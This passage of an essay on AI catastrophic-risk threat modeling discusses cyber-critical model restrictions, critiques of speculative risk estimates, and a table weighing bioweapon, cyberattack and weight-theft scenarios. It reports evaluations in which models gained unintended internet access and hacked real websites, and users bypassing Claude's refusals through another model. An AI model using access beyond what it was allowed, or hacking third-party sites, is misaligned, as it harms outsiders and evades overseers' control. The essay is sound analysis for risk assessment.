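It is hard to tell whether the restriction prevented any attacks. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models up to August 2026, but it can report only the misuse it detects. The restriction and later safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have been content with the weaker models they could already get.

Other developers have since made similar decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's case was less purely predictive, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early test results and an incident that affected Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a model evaluation. At the end of the month, Digital Journal's *Google restricts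 access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was temporarily withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public.

### The charge of speculation

Critics object that threats like these take attention from harms that are already happening. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues made this argument against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said the letter ignored worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. In a more recent example, Anthropic describes a network of dating apps whose AI personas, presented as real people, talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. This fraud already has victims, but safety frameworks give it far less space than they give biological weapons.

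A second objection is that the estimated probabilities are unreliable. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither a suitable set of past cases nor a tested theory from which to derive the probability of human extinction, so their estimates are little more than intuition. The argument is much stronger against an estimate of how many people would attempt a biological attack with an AI system's help than against a cyberattack scenario, where most of the steps have happened before.

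Listing threats can also make a company overlook others. Anthropic's report names eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. thezvi replies that dealing with these eight doesn't show much about whether the company could deal with a ninth, unless the eight serve as a test it hadn't prepared for. As evidence that Anthropic might not notice a problem, he points to evaluations in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a later review.

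The usual reply is that nobody should wait for the first incident when it could be catastrophic. Anthropic applies this argument to biological weapons, where even a few attempts could make the expected harm large. Waiting is more reasonable when small incidents are likely to come first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says this is likely for misuse in general, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. By Anthropic's account, chemical attacks fit this pattern fairly well. A biological attack may not. Anthropic warns that there might be no early signs, and a single attack could be enough to cause a disaster if the disease spreads.

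The argument from severity can justify investigating a threat before there are victims, but a team still needs evidence that the threat could happen before it spends much on prevention. Without that requirement, any imagined catastrophe would be bad enough to justify action.

### Evidence short of an incident

One way to find that evidence is to check the parts of the scenario separately.

| Threat | Who has shown interest | What somebody has already done | What is missing |
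|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon made with AI help | A few terrorists have used biological or chemical weapons, with limited casualties | Written better plans with a model in a controlled trial | Turning a plan into a working weapon |
| Catastrophic automated cyberattack | Criminals and states | Run real intrusions mostly with agents | Harm on that scale |
| Theft of a leading model's weights | Labs that covertly copy models' abilities | Entered AI companies' systems and obtained access keys | Getting the weights out of a protected system |

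On this evidence, the cyber threat requires the fewest new assumptions of the three. The biological threat requires the most, but it could also cause the most harm.

Records of how people use AI models can fill some of the gaps. Anthropic has published five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could serve good or harmful ends. In one, a platform hid its users' location and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In another, Anthropic's filters restricted a researcher working on dangerous bird flu to its weakest models, which gave limited help. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, so the cases are poor evidence that anyone is building a weapon. But threat models can already use them as good evidence that people doing sensitive work will go to some trouble to get around safeguards.

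Evidence deserves more weight if it could have gone the other way. The planning trial could have gone either way, since Sonnet 4's lower result led Anthropic to leave it with lighter protections. A scenario does not deserve more weight for being longer and more vivid, because every added step must also go right for the attacker.

How much evidence a team needs also depends on what it plans to do. A plausible attack path is enough to justify a modest precaution such as recording contractors' conversations. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin, and withholding a model denies it to defenders as well as attackers. For measures like these, a developer should have test results that outsiders can check, and should say beforehand which results would lead it to relax the measures.
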